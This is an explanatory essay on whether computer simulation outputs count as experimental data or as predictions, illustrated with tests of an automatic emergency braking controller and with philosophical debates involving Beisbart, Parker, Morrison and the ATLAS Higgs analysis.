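# Simulation outputs as experimental data or as predictions, and what the difference means for testing safety-critical systems

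## The question and the terms it needs

A computer simulation is a program that computes, step by step, how a model of some system behaves. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists began using simulations just after the Second World War, and engineers now use them to judge designs that would be slow, costly or dangerous to try out. Some philosophers of science hold that a simulation produces new empirical data, much as an experiment does. Others hold that it only works out what its assumptions imply, so its output is a prediction that still has to be tested against observation. This disagreement matters in practice when a system is safety-critical, meaning that its failure can injure or kill people, because someone must decide how much to rely on simulated tests before the system is released. Developers face the same decision when they test an AI model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with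 artificial tools and data.

### One braking controller, four tests

An automatic emergency braking system detects an imminent collision and applies a car's brakes without waiting for the driver. Its controller reads the sensors and decides when to brake. Suppose a manufacturer has built a new controller and wants to know whether cars with it will stop before hitting the car in front. Its engineers have four ways of finding out.

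The cheapest is to model everything. In this all-software run a modelled car approaches a stationary one at 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second. The modelled controller brakes when 1.5 seconds remain before impact, which is 33.3 m away. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to bite, and the car covers 6.7 m in that time. It then needs a further distance of v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ the friction coefficient between tyre and road, and g the acceleration of gravity. With μ = 1.02 that comes to 24.7 m, so the car stops after 31.3 m, two metres short of the obstacle. With μ = 0.8 it would need 38.1 m, and it hits the other car at about 31 km/h. (These figures are invented for illustration, except for the friction value of 1.02, which comes from the American test rules.)

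The engineers can also connect the real controller to a computer that sends it artificial radar and camera signals, receives its braking commands and moves the modelled car in response. This is an in-the-loop test, in which a real component runs inside a simulated environment. Suppose the real controller takes 0.2 seconds longer than its model did to process the signals. It now commands braking 28.9 m from the obstacle, but the modelled car still needs 31.3 m to stop, so the run ends in a collision. The engineers have learned of a delay in their controller that nobody had written into the program.

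Or they can put the controller into a car and drive it at a dummy on a test track. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the eCFR (the online edition of the US federal regulations), specifies such a test, and most new light vehicles must meet the standard from September 2029. The surface is dry, uniform and solid, with a peak friction coefficient of 1.02. There is no rain or fog, no bridge overhead, and nothing else standing within 7.4 m of either side of the car's path. Runs at a lead vehicle take place in daylight and begin five seconds from impact, or 111 m away for a car approaching a stationary dummy at 80 km/h. The car passes if it gives a warning and then brakes without touching the dummy.

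Finally, data can come from public traffic. In *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with automatic emergency braking were the striking vehicle in 49.1% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and in 55.3% fewer of those that caused moderate or worse injuries. Such figures exist only for controllers already on the road.

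Is the output of each test data or a prediction, and about what? The answer depends on several words that everyday talk uses loosely.

### Simulation and experiment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026) distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of "simulation". In the narrow sense, a simulation is a run of a program that approximates the solution of continuous equations in small steps a machine can carry out. For the braking car, each time step subtracts a little speed (the deceleration times the length of the step) and adds a little distance (the speed times the length of the step), until the speed reaches zero. In the broad sense, a simulation is the whole study, including choosing the model, writing and running the program, displaying the output, and justifying the engineers' conclusions.

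Whether a simulation produces data can depend on whether "simulation" means a single program run or the whole study around it. A broad study of the braking controller may include measurements of tyre friction on real asphalt. These are data by anyone's standard, but the program run only uses them as input. It would be equally lopsided to compare a single program run with a whole programme of laboratory work, including all its building and calibrating. Below, "simulation" means the program run unless the text refers to a simulation study.

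The philosopher Claus Beisbart gives the most useful account of "experiment". *Are computer simulations experiments?* (Beisbart 2017) sets out three necessary conditions. A person experiments on a system only if she intervenes on it, observes it, and does both with the overriding aim of learning how that same system behaves and reacts. The third condition excludes cases such as a potter who shapes clay and watches it closely, but only in order to finish the pot. If she wants to find out how a new sort of clay behaves, she may be experimenting. The conditions are not a full definition, and Beisbart grants that they make ordinary usage slightly more precise.

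The track test meets all three. The engineers set the car's speed, place the dummy, and record what happens, and they do so to learn about the car. The in-the-loop test also meets all three, but the system is now only the controller. The engineers feed it signals and record its commands. The study of public traffic does not, because the PARTS analysts observed without intervening. Nobody at PARTS assigned braking systems to drivers or arranged for a car to stop suddenly in front of them. The study is therefore not an experiment in this sense, although it is the only one of the four that deals with real crashes. In the all-software run, the engineers have not touched a car or a controller, but some philosophers maintain that they have still experimented on something, such as the computer.

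### Object, target, data and prediction

Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, calls the system that a researcher studies the object, and the system she wants to draw conclusions about the target. The two can be the same system, but often they are not. Researchers can also use one object to study several targets. In Parke's example, a laboratory experiment begun in 1988, twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have evolved in flasks for more than 50,000 generations. Biologists have used these populations to draw conclusions about mutation rates in disease-causing bacteria, and also about sudden jumps in the fossil record, a target much further removed from the bacteria in the flasks.

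Beisbart uses "data" for summaries of what somebody has observed about a system, with or without instruments. The form of an output doesn't show whether it is data. Beisbart mentions a study of nerve cells that compares simulated and measured firing rates in a single figure, as quantities of the same type. A logger in the test car and the program on the engineer's desk could likewise print identical columns of speeds. But the car's wheels caused only the logger's numbers, and a reader who knows how the logger works can tell from them how fast the wheels turned.

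A prediction is a claim about the target that someone derives from assumptions and that observation could support or refute. It need not be exact or concern the future. "The car stops two metres short" and "the braking distance rises with the square of the speed" are both predictions. Evidence is anything that should make someone more or less confident in a claim. Data can be evidence, and so can a prediction, provided there is independent reason to trust the assumptions behind it.

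| Test | Object: what actually runs | Data about | Prediction about |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-software run | A program | No car or controller | Whether the car would stop |
| In-the-loop test | The controller, with modelled sensors, car and traffic | When the controller calls for the brakes, given these signals | Whether the car would stop |
| Test track | A car facing a dummy | Whether this car touched the dummy in these runs | Whether such cars stop on other roads |
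| Public traffic | Cars and their drivers | Reported crashes of cars with and without the system | How the next controller will do |

Every row has an entry in the last column because the manufacturer wants to know how its new controller will behave in future traffic, and no test gives it data about that. The question "data or prediction?" therefore has a clear answer only for a particular claim, not for a test as a whole. For example, "the controller called for the brakes at 28.9 m" is data from the in-the-loop test. "The car would have hit the obstacle" is a prediction from the same test, because it depends on the modelled tyres and brakes.

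### Validity, verification and validation

A result has internal validity if it is true of the object tested. When the test car stops short of the dummy, the engineers want to be sure that the controller stopped it, rather than unusually good tyres or brakes. Much of the American standard serves this purpose. It specifies the tyre pressure, requires a brake temperature between 65 and 100 °C before each run, and requires the driver to release the accelerator pedal fully within half a second of the warning.

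External validity is the degree to which a result about the object also holds of the target. The two kinds of validity tend to conflict because, as Beisbart notes about experiments in general, intervening to isolate one factor often creates conditions unlike those outside the experiment. The dry surface and clear air make the track result easy to interpret, but they also exclude the sleet, glare and cluttered roadsides that a driver may meet. The standard itself has a similar gap, since it requires the braking system to work at speeds up to 145 km/h but prescribes runs toward a lead vehicle at no more than 100 km/h.

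Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a simulation program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks that the model represents its target well enough for the purpose at hand. In the braking example, if the simple scheme described above advances in steps of 0.3 seconds, the modelled car travels 34.8 m and crashes. With steps of 0.01 seconds, it stops after 31.5 m, close to the exact 31.3 m. The crash was a numerical error, which engineers usually catch by shortening the step and checking whether the answer settles down. But shortening the step cannot reveal that the road is wet, which requires comparing the model with observed stops on that road.

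According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Eric Winsberg objects that, in practice, modellers often choose their equations partly because a computer can handle them, and sometimes so that one error cancels another. It is then hard to say what it would mean to check the equations and the solution separately. The objection carries weight for climate models, but less for a car braking in a straight line, where the equation is short and has an exact solution to compare with.

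### What kind of thing, and how strong

Whether an output is data or a prediction, or comes from an experiment or a simulation, is a separate question from how strongly it supports a claim about real use. People confuse the two questions when they dismiss a result because "it's only a simulation".

Parke argues that whether a study counts as an experiment or a simulation does not settle in general how good its evidence is. That depends on the research area and on how much people already know about the target. We understand little about how a new combination of drugs will act in the human body, so a trial in mice, or better in human volunteers, deserves more trust than a computer model of the body. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the claim that a simulation built on good celestial mechanics will represent the planets' orbits better than any experiment could. Roush (2017)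 disagrees with Parke. *The Epistemic Superiority of Experiment to Simulation* defends the view that experiment is superior as a method, and denies that this superiority depends on the object being made of the same stuff as the target. Parke does not dispute that we learned to build good simulations from observation and experiment.

The braking tests give some support to the separation, whoever is right about the general thesis. A track run is an experiment and yields data, but a hundred clean runs on dry asphalt are weak evidence of how a car will brake on black ice. Data from public traffic also need interpretation. PARTS knew which cars were built with automatic braking but not whether the system was on when they crashed, so the 49.1% measures the effect of having the equipment, which may differ from its effect when switched on. The benefit also rose from 44% to 53% with newer generations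 of the technology, so a manufacturer that applies the older figures to its latest controller is inferring from one system to another, much as the track engineer does. Conversely, a well-checked simulation program that uses friction measured on the road in question may be a very good guide to whether a car can stop there in time.

### How the dispute arose

The comparison of computing with experiment is about as old as the electronic computer. In talks in 1946, the mathematician John von Neumann observed that physicists were running difficult and expensive experiments on systems whose equations they already knew. Winkler, Chalmers and colleagues (1987) quote his remark in *A Numerical Laboratory* that such an experiment serves "to replace a computation from an unquestioned theory by direct measurements". He thought a wind tunnel was largely a computing device for equations of fluid flow that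 nobody could solve on paper, and that a fast enough computer could take over its work. Zabusky's *Computational synergetics* reprints longer extracts from a 1946 lecture, in which von Neumann also expected computers to give mathematicians the hints they needed on nonlinear problems, where analysis had stalled.

Weapons scientists at Los Alamos wanted to know whether a hydrogen bomb would ignite, but no laboratory could reach the hundred million degrees involved, and they could not solve the equations that the theory led to. The historian of physics Galison recounts in *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone* that they built an artificial world inside the computer and called what they did there "experiments". The code did not always implement an accepted theory. In his wartime work on shock waves, von Neumann modeled a gas as beads on springs, largely because a machine could calculate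 with them, and he then had to argue that the beads could stand in for the gas. Galison concludes that simulation fell outside both theory and experiment.

Philosophers began to discuss the question seriously in the 1990s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opinion swung for roughly a quarter of a century between treating simulations as an extension of mathematical modelling and treating them as relatives of experiment. Two theses shaped the debate. The identity thesis holds that computer simulations are experiments. The dependence thesis holds that their being experiments would be a good reason, or even the only reason, to believe their results. The philosophers Stephen Norton and Frederick Suppe accepted both in 2001, arguing that simulations can justify belief precisely because they are experiments. Parke argues against the dependence thesis, which ties an output's strength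 as evidence to the kind of output it is.

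## The view that simulations are experiments and produce data

People who run simulations often work much as experimenters do. Beisbart, who rejects the view that simulations are experiments, begins with a cosmologist who fills a model universe with almost evenly spread matter, runs the program until galaxies form, and finds that the result does not match what astronomers know. She changes the starting conditions and runs it again. The outcome may well surprise her. She can analyse it with the same methods as telescope data, and she uses similar checks to make sure that a pattern is not an artefact of her method. If simulations are experiments, that explains these similarities. It also explains how people learn about the world from simulations, since nobody doubts that they learn about it from experiments.

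But an experimenter has to experiment on something. Some writers speak of experiments on theories or mathematical models. Beisbart takes this as a metaphor, because it is hard to say what intervening on a theory would be. Defenders of the identity thesis have proposed the two remaining candidates, the system being simulated and the computer that runs the program.

### Probing the world through a model

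Norton and Suppe, writing about climate science in 2001, made the bolder claim that a good simulation yields data about the real system. They point out that ordinary measurement also depends on modelling. Scientists can interpret raw readings only after turning them into a model of the data, and they often fill gaps with assumptions. To measure something they cannot observe directly, they rely on a known correspondence between it and something they can observe. Norton and Suppe argue that if such measurements are still empirical, so is a simulation that preserves the right correspondences.

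These correspondences must hold at every level from the real system to the computer. A base model describes the system in the abstract, a lumped model simplifies the base model to a resolution that a computer can handle, and the programmed computer runs the lumped model. Each level must preserve the structure of the one before it. Suppose a rule h assigns to every state s of the system a state h(s) of the model. If the system passes from s to s′ in one time step, the model must pass from h(s) to h(s′). When this holds at every level, the computer's states correspond to those of the real system as both change, and a researcher can use the simulation as an instrument for detecting real phenomena. She then obtains what Norton and Suppe, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call "empirical data about real phenomena".

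The Encyclopedia objects that these conditions are much too strict and that few real simulations meet them, because simulation almost always idealises and approximates. The model of the braking car can easily fail them because it tracks only position and speed. Two real cars can be at the same place and speed, one with cool brakes and the other with brakes overheated by a long descent. Both correspond to the same state of the model, but a second later their speeds differ. The model gives only one next state, so it cannot match both cars. The American standard controls brake temperature on the test track, so the correspondence comes closer to holding there than it would on a mountain road.

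Norton and Suppe's defenders could accept an approximate correspondence that is good enough for the purpose at hand. That standard is reasonable, but someone must then show how good the approximation is, usually by comparing the model with observed stops. The claim that the run provides information about cars then depends partly on data from outside the simulation.

### An experiment on a programmed computer

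The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that a simulation study is an experiment on the computer that runs it. She defines a simulation as a time-ordered sequence of states that represents another such sequence, and an experiment as an investigation that involves intervening on a system. A simulation by itself is not an experiment, because a sequence of states is not an investigation, but a simulation study qualifies because the researcher loads a program and starting values into a computer, runs it and observes what it does. Beisbart quotes her conclusion that in such a study "the system intervened on is a programmed digital computer". Since the computer is a material thing, the study is a material experiment.

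For Parker, a run can count as an experiment before anyone has shown that the machine resembles the car. The resemblance matters later, when the researcher draws a conclusion about cars, and here Parker treats simulations and laboratory experiments alike. A biologist who reasons from mice to people has to show that mice resemble people in the respects that matter for her question, and an engineer who reasons from a program to cars has to do the same. The resemblance may be in material or in the pattern by which quantities change. For a stopping distance, the relevant resemblance is that a number in the computer's memory falls from step to step as the car's speed would.

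Parker also had a practical reason for stressing the hardware. Machines fail, and researchers who change their computers often have to change their simulations too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the choice of computer or compiler can also alter the results. Parker thinks that anyone who forgets the machine will misjudge how far to trust its output. Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert (2009), in *Computer simulations as experiments*, accept that physical implementation has consequences but deny that it explains why simulations can represent or predict anything. They argue that the explanation lies in what the machine's states mean at different levels of description. Beisbart thinks that hardware failure is a reason to treat the computer as an instrument, which may or may not work, rather than as the object of an experiment.

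### Simulation inside a measurement: the Higgs boson

Margaret Morrison argued that models function as measuring instruments, and that the outputs of some simulations count as measurements. To measure the acceleration of gravity g with a pendulum, for example, a physicist times its swings and calculates g = 4π²L/T², where L is the pendulum's length and T is the time of one full swing. The formula describes an ideal pendulum, so a precise result requires corrections for the ways a real one differs.

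The philosopher Ronald Giere objected that the pendulum does the measuring, because it interacts with the Earth's gravity, whereas a model is abstract and interacts with nothing. He also thought it dangerous to call simulations experiments, because people might then believe that running a simulation tests the model behind it. Morrison replied that even in traditional experiments, modelling assumptions are essential to what scientists infer from causal contact. Her main example was the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle predicted by the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles.

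Massimi and Bhimji (2015), in *Computer simulations and experiments*, follow that discovery through the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, which collides protons. Detectors register only what the Higgs boson decays into, for instance two photons or four leptons (light particles such as electrons). From the total energy E and total momentum p of these products, physicists calculate the mass m of whatever decayed, using m²c⁴ = E² − p²c². They count the events at each mass, and a new particle appears as a bump in the counts. But known processes also produce photons and leptons, so physicists must know how large this background is before they can tell whether there is a bump.

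Whether an excess of events looks significant depends on the background estimate. Suppose a particle detector records 13 four-lepton events in a mass range where known processes should produce 5 on average. Only about one in 500 such searches would yield 13 or more events by chance. If the background estimate was too low and the true average is 11, almost one in three would.

The ATLAS collaboration simulated more than ten billion collisions on a worldwide network of over 100,000 computing cores. Each simulated collision goes through three stages:

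1. **Event generation.** Theory supplies the probabilities with which a collision produces various particles at various energies, and the program draws a random sample from them.
2. **Detector simulation.** A program called Geant4 sends these particles through a detailed description of the detector's materials, sensors and electronics, which draws on past measurements. It computes the signals that the real detector would give.
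3. **Event reconstruction.** Physicists work back from the signals to the particles, with the same software that they use on real collisions. The simulated events therefore contain the same mistakes as the real ones. If the software finds only half the particle tracks in the simulation, physicists know to double the number it finds in the real data.

In the four-lepton search, physicists took the background from such simulations. They used theory to calculate how many events to expect from pairs of Z bosons, which also decay into four leptons. For some other processes, they multiplied the simulated background by the ratio of observed to simulated events in a control region, a selection of real events that should contain no Higgs bosons. This part of the background therefore combined simulated and observed data. They calculated a probability below one in a billion that background alone would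 produce the four-lepton counts.

Simulation also helped to measure the new particle's mass, which the Standard Model does not predict. Physicists simulated Higgs bosons of many masses, interpolated between them, and looked for the mass whose simulated distribution best fitted the observed one. *Tune In and Find Out*, an essay on the website of the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, calls this the template method. Physicists can instead calculate as much as possible directly from theory, but they usually still need simulated data to describe how the detector responds.

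Massimi and Bhimji argue that simulations at ATLAS interacted causally with the world in every sense that critics could reasonably demand. Experimenters calibrate their instruments, for example by checking a spectrometer against the known spectral lines of hydrogen, and ATLAS physicists tuned their simulations to observed collisions. Experimenters also track how one quantity affects another. James Joule did this when he turned mechanical work into heat with a paddle wheel in water, and ATLAS physicists used simulated samples to track how the decay products depend on the Higgs mass. Finally, experimenters infer new entities from signals that stand out against a known background. Carl Anderson discovered the positron from a track that curved like an electron's but in the opposite direction, and at ATLAS, simulation supplied the background.

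Morrison went further and held that the discovery depended logically and causally on simulation. *The (un)necessity of computer simulations*, a post from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, quotes and questions her claim that it "was only possible using simulation". Massimi and Bhimji don't accept the claim, because of the two-photon search. In that search, the detector recorded so many events, and the background fell so smoothly with mass, that physicists could estimate the background under the bump by fitting a curve to the observed counts on either side. They used simulation only to check the curve. They could have done the same in the four-lepton search, but it had so few events that many different curves would have fitted. Physicists can simulate more events using only computer time, without the extra collisions that more real events require.

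The Higgs case is strong evidence that simulation can be part of an excellent experiment. It is much weaker evidence that a simulation is an experiment when nobody runs the real system alongside it. In each comparison that Massimi and Bhimji draw, the contact with nature came from real protons. If the collider had never run, ten billion simulated collisions would have shown what a Higgs boson of any given mass should look like, but not whether one existed. *Trustworthy simulations and their epistemic hierarchy* (2021) also examines the Large Hadron Collider. It sets out seven requirements that a simulation must meet before it can stand in for an experiment, but concludes that claims of parity between simulation and material measurement are unfounded.

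Morrison replies that much of the work in a particle physics experiment consists of varying parameters and comparing values, which is also what people do with simulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a dilemma for her critics, who must either accept that such work can produce knowledge or reject a good deal of particle physics. But a critic can agree that the ATLAS experiment produced knowledge and add that it did so because some of the values compared came from a detector.

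### Do simulators observe their computers?

Parker's version does not depend on contact with the target, so it needs a different objection. Beisbart argues that people who run simulations generally do not observe the computer, because observing something about a system requires learning some fact about that system. When a thermometer prints "10", a reader learns something about the room, because the room's temperature caused the number and she knows how. Now suppose a program prints "1.2" as the surface temperature of a simulated star. Some pattern of voltages in a processor caused that number, but the researcher usually does not know which one, so she learns about the simulated star and nothing about the processor.

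A defender of Parker could answer that the printout is part of the computer. Beisbart responds by changing the example. A researcher sends her program to a network, which assigns it to a machine at random and returns the output. She never finds out which computer ran the program, so it is odd to say that she observed that computer. By the same reasoning, she did not intentionally intervene on it. Beisbart finds it contrived to say that she experimented on the whole network instead.

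Defenders of Parker's view can reply that the object of the experiment is a programmed computer. People can observe a computer without understanding its electronics, just as a biologist can observe that a mouse has stopped eating without knowing what its neurons are doing. "The machine that ran this program on these inputs returned 1.2" states a fact about a machine, wherever that machine is. Similarly, a technician who tests an anonymous blood sample learns something about a person she cannot identify. Beisbart allows that a slightly wider sense of "observe" might accommodate Parker's view. He also accepts that some runs, such as those that check a machine's arithmetic, may be experiments on hardware, but he denies that every simulation includes such an experiment.

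His thought experiment about a calculating genius is a stronger objection to the identity thesis as an explanation of how simulations teach us about their targets. He imagines someone who can carry out any algorithm within milliseconds and makes the same sorts of errors as a computer. If the cosmologist gave her the galaxy program, her answers would be as useful as the computer's, and as open to doubt. Yet nobody would have experimented on a computer, on her brain or on any galaxies. So even if every simulation study is an experiment on a computer, that is not why it can teach us about galaxies. This counts heavily against Norton and Suppe, who also accept the dependence thesis. Parker can accept it more easily, since she bases the inference to the target on relevant similarity.

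### The over-control argument

It is hard to see how someone running a simulation could be experimenting on the target itself. The cosmologist neither touches nor observes the early universe, and when she sets the starting conditions she changes only her model. Beisbart also objects that simulations are over-controlled, meaning that the assumptions needed to set up the study already imply the result. The economist Mary Morgan made a related point about laboratory markets. Participants need some freedom, because no unexpected pattern can emerge if the theory or the rules determine everything they do. A deterministic simulation leaves no such room, since the program and its input determine the output as long as the hardware works. This fits Beisbart's earlier claim that simulations are arguments.

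His example is the 1887 experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, the medium that physicists of the time believed in. They needed many assumptions to build their apparatus and interpret its readings, but these did not imply what they would find. Anyone simulating the experiment would have to assume, at least implicitly, that the Earth either moves relative to the ether or does not, and the result would follow from that assumption. A simulation therefore cannot refute the assumptions built into it. Refuting them requires data or other knowledge from outside the simulation.

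Beisbart argues that a real experiment is not over-controlled just because theory already implies its result. Physicists sometimes experiment on a fluid whose equations they know but cannot solve. They could run the same experiment without knowing the equations, whereas nobody can simulate the fluid without putting some equations into the program. He also thinks simulations are over-controlled even though simulators often cannot foresee the results. Simulators trust an output because they trust the assumptions, which makes sense only if the output follows from those assumptions. Simulations that use random numbers are over-controlled too, because researchers normally make sure that the random fluctuations are too small to affect the results they care about.

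Parke, however, thinks surprise is not a good reason to distinguish simulations from experiments. Simulations often surprise researchers, who cannot see all the consequences of their code and may not have written all of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Adrian Currie replied in 2017 that there are two kinds of surprise, and that simulations lack the kind that comes from bringing theory into contact with the world.

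Parker's position withstands the over-control argument because the program and the input imply the output only if the machine works properly, so a run can reveal a fault that nobody assumed. Defenders of Morrison's view can point out that physicists tune some simulations to observations of the target, as they did with the ATLAS background. Beisbart accepts that one may say the outputs then contain empirical information about the target, but he denies that running the program is a way of observing the target. He calls over-control the most interesting of his three arguments that simulations are not experiments on the target, but also the most open to objection, because there may be no stable line between the assumptions a study needs and those it does not.

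The distinction is clear enough to be useful in the braking tests. When the engineers connected the real controller to a simulated road, they specified the tyres, brakes and obstacle in advance, but not how long the controller would take to process its signals. The test could therefore reveal the extra 0.2 seconds, which the all-software run could have shown only if someone had already written the delay into the program.

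### Simulations as models of experiments

If simulations are not experiments, their resemblance to experiments still needs explaining. Beisbart proposes that simulations can, and often do, model possible experiments. The researcher chooses the starting conditions, as an experimenter would intervene, and Beisbart calls this quasi-intervention. The program then computes how the system would react, and the researcher inspects the output, which he calls quasi-observation. The modelled experiment may be one that nobody could carry out, such as rearranging the matter in the early universe. If the model reproduces the system's reaction faithfully, the researcher learns what the real experiment would have shown. Beisbart remarks that this still does not make the simulation an experiment.

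The proposal fits the all-software braking run very well, since that run models a track test and gives a stopping distance of 31.3 m as its result. It does not cover simulations that follow the actual course of a system from its measured state, such as weather forecasts, because they do not model an intervention.

If that figure is data, Parker's view gives the clearest account of what it is data about. It records what a particular program returned on a particular machine for certain inputs. Such data are useful when the program is in question. The engineers learned that 0.3-second steps were too long when the run that used them ended in a crash that the equations do not imply. Norton and Suppe would count the figure as data about cars only if the computer's states corresponded to those of a real car on a real road as both changed over time. Running the program cannot establish that correspondence.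 The same program returns 38.1 m with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and its output does not show which coefficient is right for a given road.

Simulation can also be used as it was in the Higgs case, but only where there are observations to combine it with. Suppose the manufacturer counts the crashes of cars that have the new controller, and uses a simulation to estimate how many crashes the same cars would have had without it. The counted crashes are data about traffic. The simulated number is like the background at ATLAS: the manufacturer needs it to calculate how many crashes the controller prevented, and an error in it would distort the result. Before release there are no crashes to count, so the 31.3 m is still data about a program and a prediction about cars.

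## The view that simulations only work out what a theory implies

If the 31.3 m is a prediction about cars, somebody must have reasoned from assumptions to that figure, yet none of the engineers did the calculation. Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, argues that the run itself was the reasoning. Scientists seem to learn about planets or tomorrow's weather by running programs, although a program run observes neither. Beisbart argues that they learn as anyone does, by drawing conclusions from what they already know. He takes the idea from the philosopher John Norton (not the Stephen Norton who wrote with Suppe), who holds that thought experiments such as Galileo's falling bodies are arguments.

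The argument view consists of two claims. The reconstruction thesis is that every simulation run corresponds to an argument, with premises and a conclusion, that justifies exactly as much as the run does. The practice thesis is that running the program is carrying out that argument.

### A braking run written out as an argument

Beisbart reconstructs the simulation of a pendulum, but a braking car makes a shorter example. The car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at a constant 8 m/s². The program advances in steps of half a second, and in each step it moves the car as if it kept the speed it had when the step began. The run then corresponds to this argument:

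1. At the start, the car is at the zero mark.
2. At the start, its speed is 20 m/s.
3. In each step, the car advances by 0.5 s times its speed at the beginning of the step.
4. In each step, its speed falls by 4 m/s (0.5 s times 8 m/s²), until it stands still.
5. Therefore, the car stops after 30 m.

The steps begin at 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4 m/s, so the car covers 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 30 m. Anyone who accepts the four premises has to accept the conclusion. The premises are about a car, not just numbers. Beisbart insists on this because a simulation is always of something, and the person who runs it gives the inputs a physical meaning.

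Premise 3 is false of every braking car, since a real car also slows down during the half-second. The equation of motion gives a stopping distance of v²/(2a), where v is the starting speed and a the deceleration, which here is 400/16 = 25 m. To draw a conclusion about the car from the program's answer, an engineer therefore needs to know how far that answer can be from the exact solution, and in this case she can calculate it. In a step of length Δt the program overstates the distance by aΔt²/2, and the car takes v/(aΔt) steps to stop, so the total excess is vΔt/2, or 5 m with half-second steps. Her complete argument uses the equation, the starting values and this bound on the numerical error to conclude that the car stops between 25 and 30 m.

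Beisbart himself leaves the error bound out of his premises. They describe what the program does, and from them he concludes only that the quantities take approximately the values that the computer prints. One reason he says only "approximately" is that computers round numbers. A machine that adds 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ may return 10¹⁰ unchanged, and few researchers know their machine well enough to write its rounding into the premises. Beisbart treats any conclusion about the original equation as a further inference by the researcher. For complicated programs, she can often only estimate how large the error is.

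### Numerical error and error in the assumptions

If the road is wet and the tyres allow a deceleration of only 4 m/s², the car needs 400/8 = 50 m to stop.

| Length of step | Stopping distance if the program assumes 8 m/s² | Stopping distance if it assumes 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 30 m | 55 m |
| 0.1 s | 26 m | 51 m |
| 0.01 s | 25.1 m | 50.1 m |
| Exact solution | 25 m | 50 m |

When the engineer shortens the step, she moves down a column and can watch the numerical error shrink without leaving her desk. But if she has assumed 8 m/s² and the wet road allows only 4, shorter steps will only bring her answer closer to 25 m, when the car needs 50 m. A better method of calculation doesn't help either. A program that averages the speeds at the beginning and end of each step returns exactly 25 m, even with half-second steps.

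Beisbart proposes a standard form for stating what a run has shown: if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The braking run shows that if a car brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s, it stops after about 25 m. This remains true in the rain, because it doesn't depend on whether the road allows such braking. Beisbart thinks researchers may leave out the "if" when nobody disputes the premises. That is risky in safety work, because "The simulation showed that the car stops in 25 m" sounds like a report of an actual stop, and a reader who doesn't know the program's assumptions about the road can't tell when the figure applies.

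Validation is the task of showing that the premises are true of the target, and Beisbart acknowledges that his reconstructions leave it out. They explain how a researcher who knows the premises comes to know the conclusion, but not how she came to know the premises.

### How a derivation can teach something new

People can learn from a conclusion that the premises already imply, because they don't know everything that follows from what they know. Beisbart points out that such a conclusion can at least be new in the sense that nobody believed it before, and he asks those who want a stronger kind of novelty to explain what it would be. He quotes a report by the astronomer Steven Soter that, in extensive simulations, the eight planets greatly disturb small bodies placed on circular orbits at most locations in the solar system. The law of gravity had been known for centuries, but nobody could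 tell that it had this consequence just by looking at it.

The assumptions need not come from an established theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model that Thomas Schelling published in 1971, in which squares of two colours on a chessboard are assigned preferences about the colour of their neighbours. Even mild preferences for one's own colour led to fully segregated boards. The result shows what such preferences can do, but showing that they explain segregation in any actual city would take evidence about the people who live there.

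Nobody is tempted to call a computer proof in mathematics an observation. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share one. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer, which spent over 1,000 hours checking 1,936 arrangements of regions. No person could have checked every step by hand. Grünke (2022), in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, discusses the proof in a chapter written with J. Schweer. He suggests that mathematicians were less uneasy about its length than about possible bugs in the program or faults in the machine. He concludes that in simulations, too, nobody needs to inspect each step once there is enough assurance that the computer carries out the intended argument. A user who cannot follow the steps then relies on signs that the program and its makers are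 dependable. Such signs fit well with Parker's idea of higher-order evidence, which is evidence that other good evidence exists.

Beisbart also holds that a person could in principle reason through any simulation's argument without a computer. With half-second steps, the braking run takes five lines on paper. A weather forecast would take longer than a lifetime by hand, so in practice meteorologists need a computer, but it gives them no new source of information about the atmosphere.

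### What critics think the argument view leaves out

Grünke accepts that a single run can be reconstructed as a deduction. He denies that this fully explains how people learn from simulations, because they rarely rely on just one run. Suppose the engineer simulates stops from 10, 20 and 40 m/s with very short time steps and gets about 6, 25 and 100 m. She concludes that the distance always quadruples when the speed doubles. The three runs together don't imply that rule, so she has inferred it by induction. She could instead derive it with a line of algebra, but someone who studies storms with a large program usually can't derive general patterns this way.

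Beisbart limited his thesis to the single run and expected the further inferences to be largely inductive. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much a theory of single runs explains. Grünke has a good point here, since engineers who assess a design look at patterns across many runs. But induction over runs doesn't add information about the target that the runs lacked. For example, a thousand runs that all assume a dry road can only show a pattern for dry roads.

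He also questions Beisbart's remark that validation, too, consists of inferences. Experimenters also have to infer conclusions about the world from their readings, so using inference does not set simulations apart. On the argument view, simulations differ from experiments in where their information comes from. Grünke reports that Beisbart and John Norton wrote in a joint paper that experiments get their power from discovery and simulations get theirs from inference. The engineer on the test track also reasons, but one of her premises is a distance she has just measured.

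Buzzoni is more hostile to the argument view in *Thought experiments, computer simulations, and real world experiments in scientific knowledge* (2025). He thinks it turns simulations of real things into pieces of logic and cuts them off from concrete situations that somebody could set up and test. This seems unfair to Beisbart, who rejects a purely mathematical reconstruction. A single drive on a wet road can refute the claim "the car stops after 25 m", even though that claim is the conclusion of a deduction.

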